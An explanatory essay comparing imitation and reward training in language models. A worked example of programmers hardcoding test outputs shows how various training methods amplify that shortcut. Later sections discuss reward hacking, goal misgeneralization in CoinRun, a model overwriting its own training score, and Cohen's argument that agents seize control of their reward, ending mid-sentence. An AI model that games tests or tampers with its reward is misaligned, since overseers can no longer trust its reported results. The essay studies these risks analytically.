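# Imitation training, reward training and what a model will pursue

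## Training by imitation and training by reward

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the text so far. A program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it assigns these probabilities.

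Developers train models in two different ways. In imitation training, they take a record of what somebody did in some situation and adjust the model to make that behaviour more likely. In reward training, which the technical literature calls reinforcement learning (RL), they let the model act, score the result, and make well-scored behaviour more likely. Nearly all of today's chatbots and coding assistants have had both. The two kinds of training support different expectations about what a model will pursue, how it will behave in new situations and how it will go wrong. It is easy to misapply a conclusion about one kind to a model that owes its behaviour mostly to the other.

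Both kinds of training adjust a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action in a situation. The term is common in robotics, where the situation might be a camera image and the action a turn of the wheel. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) applies it to language, where the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's next-token probabilities. Having a policy does not imply having a purpose, since a driver who flips a coin at every fork in the road is also following one.

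### The stages a model goes through

The usual order, as Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, give it, is pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, then RL.

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. Developers gather an enormous collection of text and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model is scored only on the probability it gave to the actual continuation, not on whether the text is true or useful. The result is called a base model, which is a model that has had only pretraining.

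Next-token prediction is a form of imitation in which the people who wrote the text serve as demonstrators, though they didn't set out to demonstrate anything. Wulfmeier and colleagues treat it as the equivalent of behaviour cloning, the robotics term for copying recorded actions. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as acquiring a policy from data on how one or more proficient agents behave. It adds that the usual aim is to reproduce the expert's behaviour, though some methods try to improve on it. But writers of internet text include people who are mistaken, joking or lying, and a model lowers its prediction error by anticipating them as well.

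Predicting text well requires more than knowing which words tend to go together. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page that begins "What is 347 × 28?" and goes on to a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a model needs something like the procedure for long multiplication. Another example is a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he has been quietly pursuing himself. To continue it plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. A base model can even do rudimentary work as an assistant if the developer sets out the input as a dialogue, perhaps with a dozen or so sample conversations in front. The model is still predicting how a document continues, and the likeliest continuation of this one is a helpful reply.

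Supervised fine-tuning is still imitation: it continues with the same objective on a much smaller, better-chosen set of example answers. Amo Alonso and Pavone say it draws out and formats abilities the model already has more than it adds new ones.

The demonstrator can also be another model. In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose written-out reasoning became training data for smaller models. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis use "distillation" more narrowly. At a crossroads, their imitator learns only that the expert turned right, whereas their distilled student learns that the teacher gave a right turn a probability of, say, 80%. People who work on language models tend to use the word for both. Distillation makes it harder to call a model a "pure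 imitator", because the student can learn by imitation what its teacher learned from reward training. The same issue can arise in pretraining. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists synthetic data from other models among the training material.

Many models get their reward training through RL from human feedback. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people pick the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on these choices to estimate how much people would like an answthat nobody has looked at. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score therefore estimates human approval, which can differ from the quality of the answer, though one hopes people usually prefer better answers.

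RL on checkable tasks does not need the estimate. The model attempts a math problem or a programming task, and a program checks whether the answer matches or the code passes its tests. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a practical reason for this approach. Every task in that model's RL stage had an unambiguous check, so the developers never had to train a reward model whose errors might overwhelm the signal. Attempts can run to many pages of reasoning, but nobody has to supply an example of a good attempt because checking the result at the end is enough.

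Both forms of RL are on-policy, meaning that the model trains on its own outputs. Unlike imitation, RL can therefore reinforce a method that the model finds by chance and no demonstrator used. However, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage, points out that RL reshapes the attempts a model already makes and cannot reinforce one that it never makes. At least at the start, imitation training determines which attempts are available to reinforce.

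### How much of each

Leading companies disclose little about the proportions, so the clearest figures come from a smaller model whose makers published everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained a 32-billion-parameter model. The institute pretrained it on about 5.5 trillion tokens, then trained it further on text rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and briefly on long documents. It then fine-tuned the model on examples of step-by-step reasoning, tuned it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used RL, largely on checkable tasks. The first three stages, which produced the base model, took 47 of the roughly 56 days of training, and fine-tuning, preference tuning and RL took the other nine.

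Developers don't always follow this conventional order. The Olmo team also made versions by applying RL to the base model without fine-tuning it first. *What Broke & Why* reports that developers who train for reasoning and agent work often leave out preference tuning. So a reader told only that a model "has had RL" doesn't know which kind it had, how much, or what training came before it.

Developers have used more reinforcement learning (RL) since 2024. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) says that progress from 2018 to 2023 came mainly from enlarging pretraining, by a factor of a million between OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-4, and describes a "massive shift" since then in how developers train the leading models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training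 (all training after the base model) and from extra computation at the time of use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it scaled up RL twentyfold for its coding model, using the same pretrained model, until post-training had used more computation than pretraining.

Composer alone is not enough evidence to conclude that pretraining will hardly matter in future. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested the trade-off between pretraining and RL on small models by starting RL at different points in pretraining while holding the total compute budget fixed. With small budgets, using most of the compute for pretraining worked better, because RL could not make up for a weak start. The best share for RL grew with the budget. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), which uses a much simplified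 network, finds that pretraining keeps the largest share in the best allocation, and that the best share for RL first rises with the budget and later falls.

Computation is also a poor measure of influence. The Oxford piece estimates that the move to RL cuts the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. A single pass or fail at the end of a long attempt carries very little information, while in pretraining the model learns from every token. Most of a model's knowledge could therefore come from imitation even if it spent most of its training hours on reward. This doesn't settle whether most of its *aims* would also come from imitation, since a small amount of information can be enough to decide which of several existing habits prevails.

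### A failing test

For example, suppose many programmers each have a piece of software that fails a test. The test gives the software a particular input and checks that it returns the right output. Of these programmers, 70% write a proper fix, 25% ask a colleague for help, and 5% hardcode the expected output, meaning they add a line that returns the right answer for that input without fixing the fault. A proper fix passes the test 60% of the time, since repairs often miss something. Hardcoding always passes, and asking for help never does, because it doesn't change the code.

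| What the programmer does | Share of programmers | Chance of passing the test | Perfect imitator | Perfect maximizer of passed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a proper fix | 70% | 60% | 70% | 0% |
| Asks for help | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Hardcodes the output | 5% | 100% | 5% | 100% |

A model that perfectly imitates these programmers takes each action as often as they did, so it hardcodes 5% of the time regardless of the pass rates. That 5% describes the group, and it should shrink if the earlier text makes clear that this programmer is scrupulous. A model that perfectly maximizes passed tests hardcodes every time, because the other two actions sometimes fail. How often the humans chose each action doesn't affect this, and neither does the test writers' wish for working software, because the score counts only passed tests.

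Now suppose the developers add a second, hidden test that catches hardcoding. The maximizer stops hardcoding once they retrain it with the new scoring. The imitator, retrained on the same records, still hardcodes one time in twenty. To change its behavior, the developers would have to change the demonstrations it learns from.

Real models fall somewhere between the two right-hand columns, because they copy imperfectly and RL stops well short of perfect maximization. But the two ideal cases are precise enough to check arguments against, and three common arguments look weak when checked this way.

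### Three inferences that do not go through

The claim that a model "only predicts text, so it pursues nothing" rests on a false premise when people apply it to chatbots and coding agents that have also had reward training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, states that the company's reasoning models "are trained to reason through reinforcement learning". The confusion is understandable because reward training doesn't change the output format, and the model still emits next-token probabilities as the base model did. But those probabilities no longer forecast what some writer would put next. The perfect maximizer's 100% probability on hardcoding, for instance, is not a prediction of what any population of programmers would do.

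Even for a base model, the conclusion that the system pursues nothing would need a separate argument, because predicting David involves modelling what David wants. Marks and colleagues defend a version of "it is still predicting", in which post-training refines one character, the Assistant, and the model continues to simulate it. But they think it makes sense to ascribe goals to that character, and they leave open whether the underlying network has any agency beyond it. Their view therefore does not support the conclusion that the system pursues nothing.

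RL, by definition, raises the probability of behaviour that scored well. It does not follow that a model trained on reward wants reward. The score is an input to the training algorithm and need not appear anywhere in the text that the model reads. A model that has learned to hardcode every time might have a fixed habit of hardcoding when it meets a failing test, or it might be aiming to pass the test, or to get a high mark from whoever is grading. All three earn the same score in training, so the score is not evidence for one over the others. They would lead to different behaviour in a new setting, such as one where the model could get the mark without touching the code. Some models may turn out to aim at reward. The idea is not far-fetched, since OpenAI's system card tracks cases in which a model reasons explicitly about how it will be graded. But it is a claim about what a particular network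 learned, and it needs evidence from that network.

A third error is to take an argument about agents that learned everything from reward and apply it unchanged to a model that learned mostly by imitation. This error gets less attention, probably because the people who make it tend to get the theory right. A program that starts with random moves in a video game and learns only from the score has no human way of playing to fall back on, so it is reasonable to expect it to exploit any gap between the score and what the designers meant. "It will always hardcode" is a theorem about the perfect maximizer in the table, not about a model that began at 70/25/5 and then had nine days of post-training, only part of it RL. Wulfmeier and colleagues note that the earlier imitation carries over into RL from human feedback because the imitation-trained model supplies the first answers to be scored and developers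 commonly add a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model. How close the model comes to always hardcoding depends on how strong that penalty is, how long the reward training lasts, and how often the model hardcoded to begin with.

None of this exempts language models permanently. The description "mostly an imitator" fits the first Olmo 3 models fairly well, but someone would have to show that it fits a system like Composer 1.5, whose post-training used more computation than its pretraining.

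## Where the mathematical line between the two runs

In the failing-test example, the perfect imitator and the perfect maximizer each score best on a different measure. The formulas for the two measures look much alike, and researchers have given several proofs that reward training is really imitation, or the reverse. The proofs are mostly sound, but they depend on conditions that people often leave out when they repeat the conclusions.

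### Two objectives

Write $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to action $a$ in situation $x$. An action can be one token or a whole answer. Imitation training maximizes the average log-probability of what the demonstrator $d$ did:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim d}\,[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)]$$

Reward training maximizes the average reward $r$ over what the model itself does:

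$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\,[r(x, a)]$$

In the example, a model that matches the programmers' 70/25/5 split (proper fix, asking for help, hardcoding) has an average log-probability of −0.75, using natural logarithms, which is the highest possible. A model at 90/8/2 gets −0.90. One that never hardcodes gets minus infinity, because it gives zero probability to something that one programmer in twenty did. The faithful imitator's average reward is only 0.47, since 47% of its attempts pass, while a model that always hardcodes gets 1.

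With the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_0$, the objective becomes:

$$J_\beta(\theta) = J(\theta) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. Always hardcoding has a divergence of about 3.0 from the 70/25/5 start. At $\beta = 0.5$ the penalty is 1.5, which exceeds the reward of 1. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.3, and always hardcoding scores higher than staying at the start.

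### Two directions of KL divergence

The KL divergence of $p$ from $q$ is $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$. It is not symmetric, because the average is weighted by $p$ alone.

Maximizing $L$ amounts to minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(d \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. This divergence averages over the demonstrator's actions, so it heavily penalizes the model for leaving out anything the demonstrator does. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, d)$, averages over the model's own actions, so it penalizes the model for doing things the demonstrator rarely does, but only slightly for leaving things out. For a policy that always writes a proper fix, the divergence from the programmers is infinite in the imitation direction and 0.36 in the reverse direction.

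Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, use this contrast to explain why supervised fine-tuning spreads probability over everything in the data, including a long tail of poor answers, while RL from human feedback concentrates it on answers that score well. This textbook account is incomplete, because if a model is flexible enough to match its target exactly, both divergences reach zero at the same policy. The direction then stops mattering, and the result depends on the target. GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trace the loss of diversity to the objective itself, whichever algorithm optimizes it. They find that when the penalty is weak, the target tends to be concentrated already, whichever direction the penalty uses.

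### One gradient, two sources of samples

Training moves the parameters in small steps along the gradient, the direction in which the objective rises fastest. For imitation the gradient is

$$\nabla L = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim d}\,[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)]$$

For reward training the model's own probabilities decide which actions enter the average, so the gradient has to account for their changing. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$, the result is

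$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\,[r(x, a)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)]$$

This is the policy gradient, and the REINFORCE algorithm estimates it from samples. It differs from the imitation gradient in that the model supplies the samples and the reward weights them. In 100 attempts at the failing test, the model writes 42 fixes that pass and 28 that don't, asks for help 25 times, and hardcodes 5 times. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 otherwise, the update is an imitation step on the 47 passing attempts, which include the 5 hardcoded ones. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) describes most RL on language models as supervised learning in which the model generates its own examples.

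*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes the reverse translation, rewriting supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient. The reward is 1 if the model's answer exactly matches the demonstrator's and 0 otherwise, and each match is weighted by 1 divided by the probability the model gave that answer. At the start of the example, a match on hardcoding has a weight of 20 and a match on a proper fix 1.4.

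That inverse weighting is why imitation training reproduces how often the programmer takes each action. Without it, a model rewarded for matching the programmer would always write a proper fix, because that is the most common action and matches 70% of the time. Wu and colleagues recommend cancelling the inverse weight. On five mathematics benchmarks, their version raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 15.9 to 31.6, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 18.0. Concentrating on one answer probably does little harm in mathematics, where one answer is usually right, but it would be a poor way to learn how often programmers ask for help.

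*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out a limit of this rewriting. In a long answer, each token of a demonstration follows the demonstrator's earlier tokens. The rewriting treats the next token as if the model had sampled it, but the model still doesn't continue from its own earlier tokens, as it does in reward training.

### Filtering and imitating, round after round

Suppose the developers let the model attempt the task many times, keep only the attempts that pass, and fine-tune on those by ordinary imitation. This is called rejection sampling, or expert iteration if they repeat the cycle with each improved model. The fine-tuning step has no reward term. Of every 100 attempts, 42 proper fixes and 5 hardcodes pass, so a model that imitates them perfectly writes a proper fix 89.4% of the time and hardcodes 10.6% of the time.

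In each round, all the hardcodes survive but only 60% of the attempted fixes do, which multiplies the ratio of hardcoding to fixing by 1/0.6. The model hardcodes 60% of the time after six rounds and 92% after ten. The pass rate climbs from 47% at the start to 84% after six rounds, but the share of attempts that actually repair the software rises to 54% after one round and then falls to 24% after six.

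*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* reaches a similar conclusion for ordinary reward training. Under idealized learning dynamics, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of any two outcomes changes linearly. The paper therefore attributes the narrowing to the expected-reward objective, where others had explained it by poor exploration or a weak penalty.

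The calculation assumes that whether a proper fix works is a matter of chance. If the model could learn which fixes work, it would learn in the first round to write only those. All its outputs would then pass, further filtering would remove nothing, and hardcoding would stay at 10.6%. Real models presumably fall in between, since practice makes them better at fixes but not infallible. The drift towards hardcoding therefore depends on proper fixes staying less reliable than hardcoding, as one would expect on hard tasks.

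This procedure has no penalty for diverging from the starting model. *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on training AI agents, notes that the developers limit divergence only implicitly, by limiting the number of training rounds.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

With an explicit penalty, the best policy has a closed form. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives it for a fixed set of actions, each with an expected reward $V(a)$:

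$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{V(a)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The expected rewards in the example are 0.6 for a proper fix, 0 for asking for help and 1 for hardcoding. At $\beta = 0.5$ the best policy writes a proper fix about 79% of the time, asks for help 8.5% of the time and hardcodes 12.5% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$ it writes a proper fix 20% of the time and hardcodes 80% of the time. Proper fixes and hardcoding are equally common at a $\beta$ of about 0.15.

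The same paper proves that such a policy never entirely drops an action the starting model had some chance of taking, and presents this as a guarantee against collapse. The guarantee is weak, because at $\beta = 0.1$ the model still asks for help but only about once in 5,500 attempts.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley read the formula as Bayes' rule, which describes how to revise a belief in light of evidence. The starting model is the prior belief, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and the best policy is the revised belief. They observe that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They doubt that RL is the right framework for fine-tuning, because maximizing reward without the penalty ruins a language model,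 and some methods that minimize a divergence without being RL work well.

The formula ties the trained model to the one it started from, but how tightly depends on $\beta$, which the Bayesian vocabulary makes easy to forget. At $\beta = 0.1$ the "evidence" favours hardcoding over asking for help by a factor of 22,000, which would outweigh almost any prior. There is also a gap between the formula and practice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a certain distance, and doubts that the Bayesian result strictly applies to early stopping.

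Repeated filtering and the KL penalty are closely related. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that produces several outputs, from which a person keeps one and is more likely to choose a better one. The next model imitates the kept outputs. When the person has very many outputs to choose from, $t$ rounds of this give exactly the KL-penalized optimum with $\beta = 1/t$. If the pass rates serve as the reward, two rounds would produce the 79/8.5/12.5 policy and ten rounds the one that hardcodes 80% of the time. This selection is more lenient than a pass-or-fail filter, so hardcoding spreads more slowly. It still takes over eventually, because the process converges on the highest-reward outputs that the original model could produce.

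### Preference pairs and requested scores

Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of answers to the same request, one of which people preferred. It needs no separate reward model and no new samples during training. It treats $\beta \log (\pi_\theta / \pi_0)$, which is $\beta$ times the amount by which training has raised an answer's log-probability, as that answer's implied reward, and trains the model to give the preferred answer the higher implied reward. *GVPO++* (2026) writes the gradient in the same form as the others, as the imitation gradient on the preferred answer minus the imitation gradient on the rejected one. Both terms have the same weight, which is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the model learns the right order. DPO therefore learns from a fixed collection of answers, as imitation does, but also lowers the probability of bad answers,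 as reward training does.

To build a return-conditioned model, developers label every record with the score it achieved and train the model by imitation to predict the action from the situation and the score. They then ask for a high score when they use the model. *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* (Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta, 2020) presents the broader idea. A perfect model trained this way on the programmers' records and asked for a pass would hardcode 10.6% of the time, because that is the share of hardcoders among the programmers who passed. This is the same rate as after one round of filtering, and longer training would not change it.

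### What the equivalence theorems cover

Fine-tuning on curated examples maximizes a lower bound on the RL objective, as Qin and Springenberg (2025) show in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*. In other words, it pushes up a guaranteed minimum on the reward. The proof, which Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) set out in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, uses the inequality $u \geq 1 + \log u$, which is exact only at $u = 1$. For the example, keeping the constants, the bound is

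$$J(\theta) \;\geq\; 0.47 \times \left(1 + \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{passing}}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\right]\right)$$

At the start, the true pass rate and the lower bound are both 0.47. After one round of filtered imitation, the true pass rate is 0.64 and the bound is still close, at 0.61. For a model that always hardcodes, the true pass rate is 1 and the bound is minus infinity. The bound is useless for this policy, which has the highest reward, and is maximized by the 89.4/10.6 policy instead. Zhu and colleagues note that, in general, the bound loosens as the model moves away from the source of its data. Qin and Springenberg's theorem helps explain why fine-tuning on good examples works so well, but it doesn't imply that the fine-tuned model is a reward maximizer.

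Xiao and colleagues prove that RL from human feedback is equivalent to imitating the answers people chose. Fitting the reward model to people's choices is the same calculation as fitting an idealized policy to the chosen answers. The RL step then copies that policy into the language model by minimizing the reverse KL divergence, which tends to concentrate the model on the policy's most likely answers. The equivalence requires $\beta = 1$ and a rough approximation in which the two answers in each pair stand in for everything the starting model might write. The "demonstrator" being imitated is a hypothetical writer who produces only preferred answers.

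*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the cleanest account of when the two methods are equivalent. If the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of reward functions, and the optimization is exact, RL from human feedback produces the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the preference data. If training also keeps the policy close to a starting model, and one further assumption holds, it produces the same policy as DPO. In the paper's experiments, however, training on fresh samples worked better. Swamy and colleagues argue that this is probably because judging an answer is easier to learn than writing one.

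The word "likelihood" causes some confusion here. In pretraining it refers to the probability of the text that people wrote. In Swamy and colleagues' theorem it refers to the probability of people's choices between answers. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, use it for the probability $p$ that the model gets a question right. They expand its logarithm as

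$$\log p = -(1-p) - \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} - \frac{(1-p)^3}{3} - \cdots$$

and show that standard reward training optimizes only the first term. Keeping more terms gives more weight to questions that the model rarely gets right. It is a useful result about how to divide effort between easy and hard questions, but on a single question it changes nothing about the destination, as Davis and Recht point out for any such rescaling. A model that maximizes the likelihood of passing the test hardcodes every time, just like one that maximizes the pass rate.

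Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. A fine-tuned model therefore contains an implicit reward for every token, which they recover and use to improve the model further. This doesn't show that the imitator is pursuing that reward, because one can read a reward off any policy by taking the logarithms of its probabilities. For example, the imitator that makes a proper fix 70% of the time, asks for help 25% and hardcodes 5% is optimal if those actions earn rewards of log 0.7, log 0.25 and log 0.05, plus a bonus for randomness. One can also construct such a reward for the driver who flips a coin at every fork.

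### Selection on the model's own behaviour, repeated

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trainer built on the shared gradient. It applies one loss to everything from pretraining text to the model's own successful attempts, and changes only the mixture over time. On reasoning puzzles, a 124-million-parameter model trained on mixed sources reached higher accuracy than one trained in the usual separate stages with the same amount of computation. If one trainer can do both kinds of training, the update rule can't be what distinguishes them.

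Imitation training and reward training differ in where the examples come from and what happens to them. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, divides methods mainly by the source of their examples, separating on-policy training from the rest. This is a sensible first distinction, but the source alone doesn't determine the outcome. A model that imitates its own attempts without any selection doesn't change on average, because the expected gradient is zero when every action has the same reward. Selection alone also has a limited effect. If developers filter the programmers' records and train on what is left, the hardcoding rate is 10.6%, and further training on those records doesn't change it. Hardcoding approaches 100% only when the updated model keeps producing the next batch for selection.

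| Method | Whose actions | What sets the weights | Lowers the probability of failures directly | Hardcoding in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | Programmers' | Nothing; all count equally | No | 5% |
| Return-conditioned, asked for a pass | Programmers' | Nothing; each record carries its score | No | 10.6% |
| Filtered imitation, one round | Model's | Pass or fail | No | 10.6% |
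| Filtered imitation, six rounds | Model's, renewed each round | Pass or fail | No | 60% |
| RL with KL penalty, $\beta = 0.5$ | Model's, renewed constantly | Reward and penalty | Usually | 12.5% |
| RL with KL penalty, $\beta = 0.1$ | Model's, renewed constantly | Reward and penalty | Usually | 80% |
| RL without penalty, run to the end | Model's, renewed constantly | Reward | Usually | 100% |

RL algorithms commonly subtract the average reward from each score, so that in the example a pass counts +0.53 and a failure −0.47, and training lowers the probability of failures. In theory, subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average gradient on fresh samples, but it matters in real training, which uses a limited number of samples and often reuses them. According to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), training only on successes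 makes a model's single attempts more accurate but its answers less varied, while training only on failures improves results whether the model gets one attempt or many. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) warns that training on failures from a fixed batch can wreck a model. Removing the failures prevents this, but keeps the model closer to whatever produced the batch until the developers sample again. Still, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that simply filtering for successes was competitive with two standard RL algorithms.

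The name of a training method is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave. Suppose a team filters its model's attempts and fine-tunes on the ones it keeps, and does this for ten rounds. It can truthfully report that it used only supervised fine-tuning, but in the example its model would hardcode 92% of the time. RL with $\beta = 0.5$ would produce a model that hardcodes 12.5% of the time.

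## Whether reward training makes a model pursue reward

The formulas for reward training predict how often a model will hardcode the answer to a failing test, but not what the model is aiming at, which matters once the situation changes. A reward-trained model might pursue the reward signal, meaning the score that goes into the training algorithm. It might pursue the task its developers intended, which here is to produce working software. It might pursue a proxy that coincided with reward in training, such as a report that all tests have passed. Or it might have no stable aim, only habits triggered by particular cues.

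### A choice that tells them apart

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the essay at the centre of this debate, defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimizer would rather get the reward without eating the pizza than eat the pizza without getting the reward. The agent doesn't need an explicit representation of reward to meet this definition.

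A choice between three options is needed to cover all four possibilities. Suppose a coding model that has had a lot of RL on failing tests can do only one of these. It can fix the software in a way that the tests don't detect and nobody scores. It can hardcode the expected outputs so that the tests pass, even though they no longer count towards the score. Or it can write a perfect score into the training record without changing the code.

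| What the model pursues | Its choice | After the developers move the score to another file |
|---|---|---|
| The reward signal | Writes itself a perfect score | Looks for the new file and does the same there |
| The intended task | Repairs the software | Repairs the software |
| A proxy (passing tests) | Hardcodes | Hardcodes |
| Nothing stable | Depends on wording and layout | Changes unpredictably |

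The last column is included because a fixed habit can look like an aim. A model that has only learned to edit one file will keep editing it after the score has moved. For the same reason, researchers would want a version in which hardcoding fails but another trick makes the tests pass. They would also have to vary the setting and wording, and check that the model knows what each option leads to.

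A reward optimizer that suspects the researchers are scoring its choice would repair the software because it expects the repair to score best. This makes it harder to distinguish from a model that cares about working software.

### Running right in CoinRun

Reward training can produce agents that competently pursue a proxy, as Langosco and colleagues showed in 2022. They trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level and earns a reward for collecting a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so heading for the coin and heading right earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still handled the obstacles well but tended to run past the coin to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralization. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues,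 2026) cites the CoinRun result as a famous case of the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

The reward in CoinRun was specified correctly, since it went to agents that did what the designers wanted. In specification gaming, by contrast, the model scores well by a route that the designers failed to rule out. An agent that runs past the coin fails the task and gets no reward, so it is clearly not a reward optimizer. But these agents learned one game from scratch and saw only the game screen, so they had little opportunity to form a concept of reward. A language model, by contrast, is trained on text about rewards, grades and examinations before its reward training begins.

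### Turner's argument

In the essay, Turner argues against the common expectation that enough RL training will produce agents that pursue their reward.

1. Reward acts on the network through the update, and the network need never receive the score itself. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", to get rid of its associations with pleasure.
2. The update makes rewarded actions more likely in similar situations by strengthening whatever in the network produced them. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin, training strengthens the robot's ability to recognise trash and its tendency to pick it up.
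3. A network that has not been acting for the sake of reward has no such motive for the update to strengthen. The robot may later work out that the button triggers updates, but nothing in its training so far gives it a reason to want them.
4. A robot that already cares about putting trash away has a reason to leave the button alone. Pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and then less trash would get put away.

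Turner doubts that an early, half-trained robot would come to care about reward by happening to think about it and having that thought reinforced. If the robot worked in a blue room, a thought such as "this will lead to the wall being blue" would also accompany every reward, yet nobody expects the robot to end up caring about blue walls.

Training selects for anything that always goes along with reward, such as running right in CoinRun, just as strongly as it selects for seeking reward. This answers the common objection that selecting for high reward must produce agents that seek it. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected for passing on genes and produced people who mostly care about other things. He also points out that the theorems proving that certain RL algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward rely on conditions that don't hold for real agents, since an AI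 that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself. If the theorems did apply to people, anyone's brain could force them to travel across the world for cocaine because the drug would be so rewarding.

The essay defends two claims, the first more secure than the second. The first is that training an agent with reward does not, by definition, make reward its goal. The form of the policy gradient is enough to establish this. The second is a prediction that reward will not become the agent's main goal, though Turner allows for weaker, secondary desires for it. This prediction depends on the network starting out with no thoughts about reward. The comparison with evolution doesn't establish the prediction, because one case in which selection for something failed to produce pursuit of it shows only that this can happen. Turner also admitted to not having analysed what changes when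 a pretrained language model is trained with RL, which is now the most important case.

Experts still conflate the two claims. Turner recounts that he challenged a slide shown at a workshop by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and that Bengio was incredulous. A commenter suspected a misunderstanding, since the training algorithm searches for a policy with high reward but the policy it finds need not seek reward itself. Turner replied that Bengio had meant the trained policies. The field's vocabulary probably adds to the confusion. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the "reward hypothesis" as one of the dogmas. This is the hypothesis that all goals can be thought of as maximizing a reward signal. Even if designers can express any goal this way, the agent they train may not adopt it.

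### The case for expecting agents to seize their reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). Cohen explains the reasoning in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, using an imaginary box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to an AI as its reward.

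The AI's reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera records. Its past experience fits both explanations equally well, because the two numbers have always matched. The AI could test this by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera, and its reward would then match the number on the paper. After that, an AI that maximizes reward will try to control what the camera records, and the state of the world will matter to it only as far as it affects the recording.

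Cohen makes several assumptions to get there:

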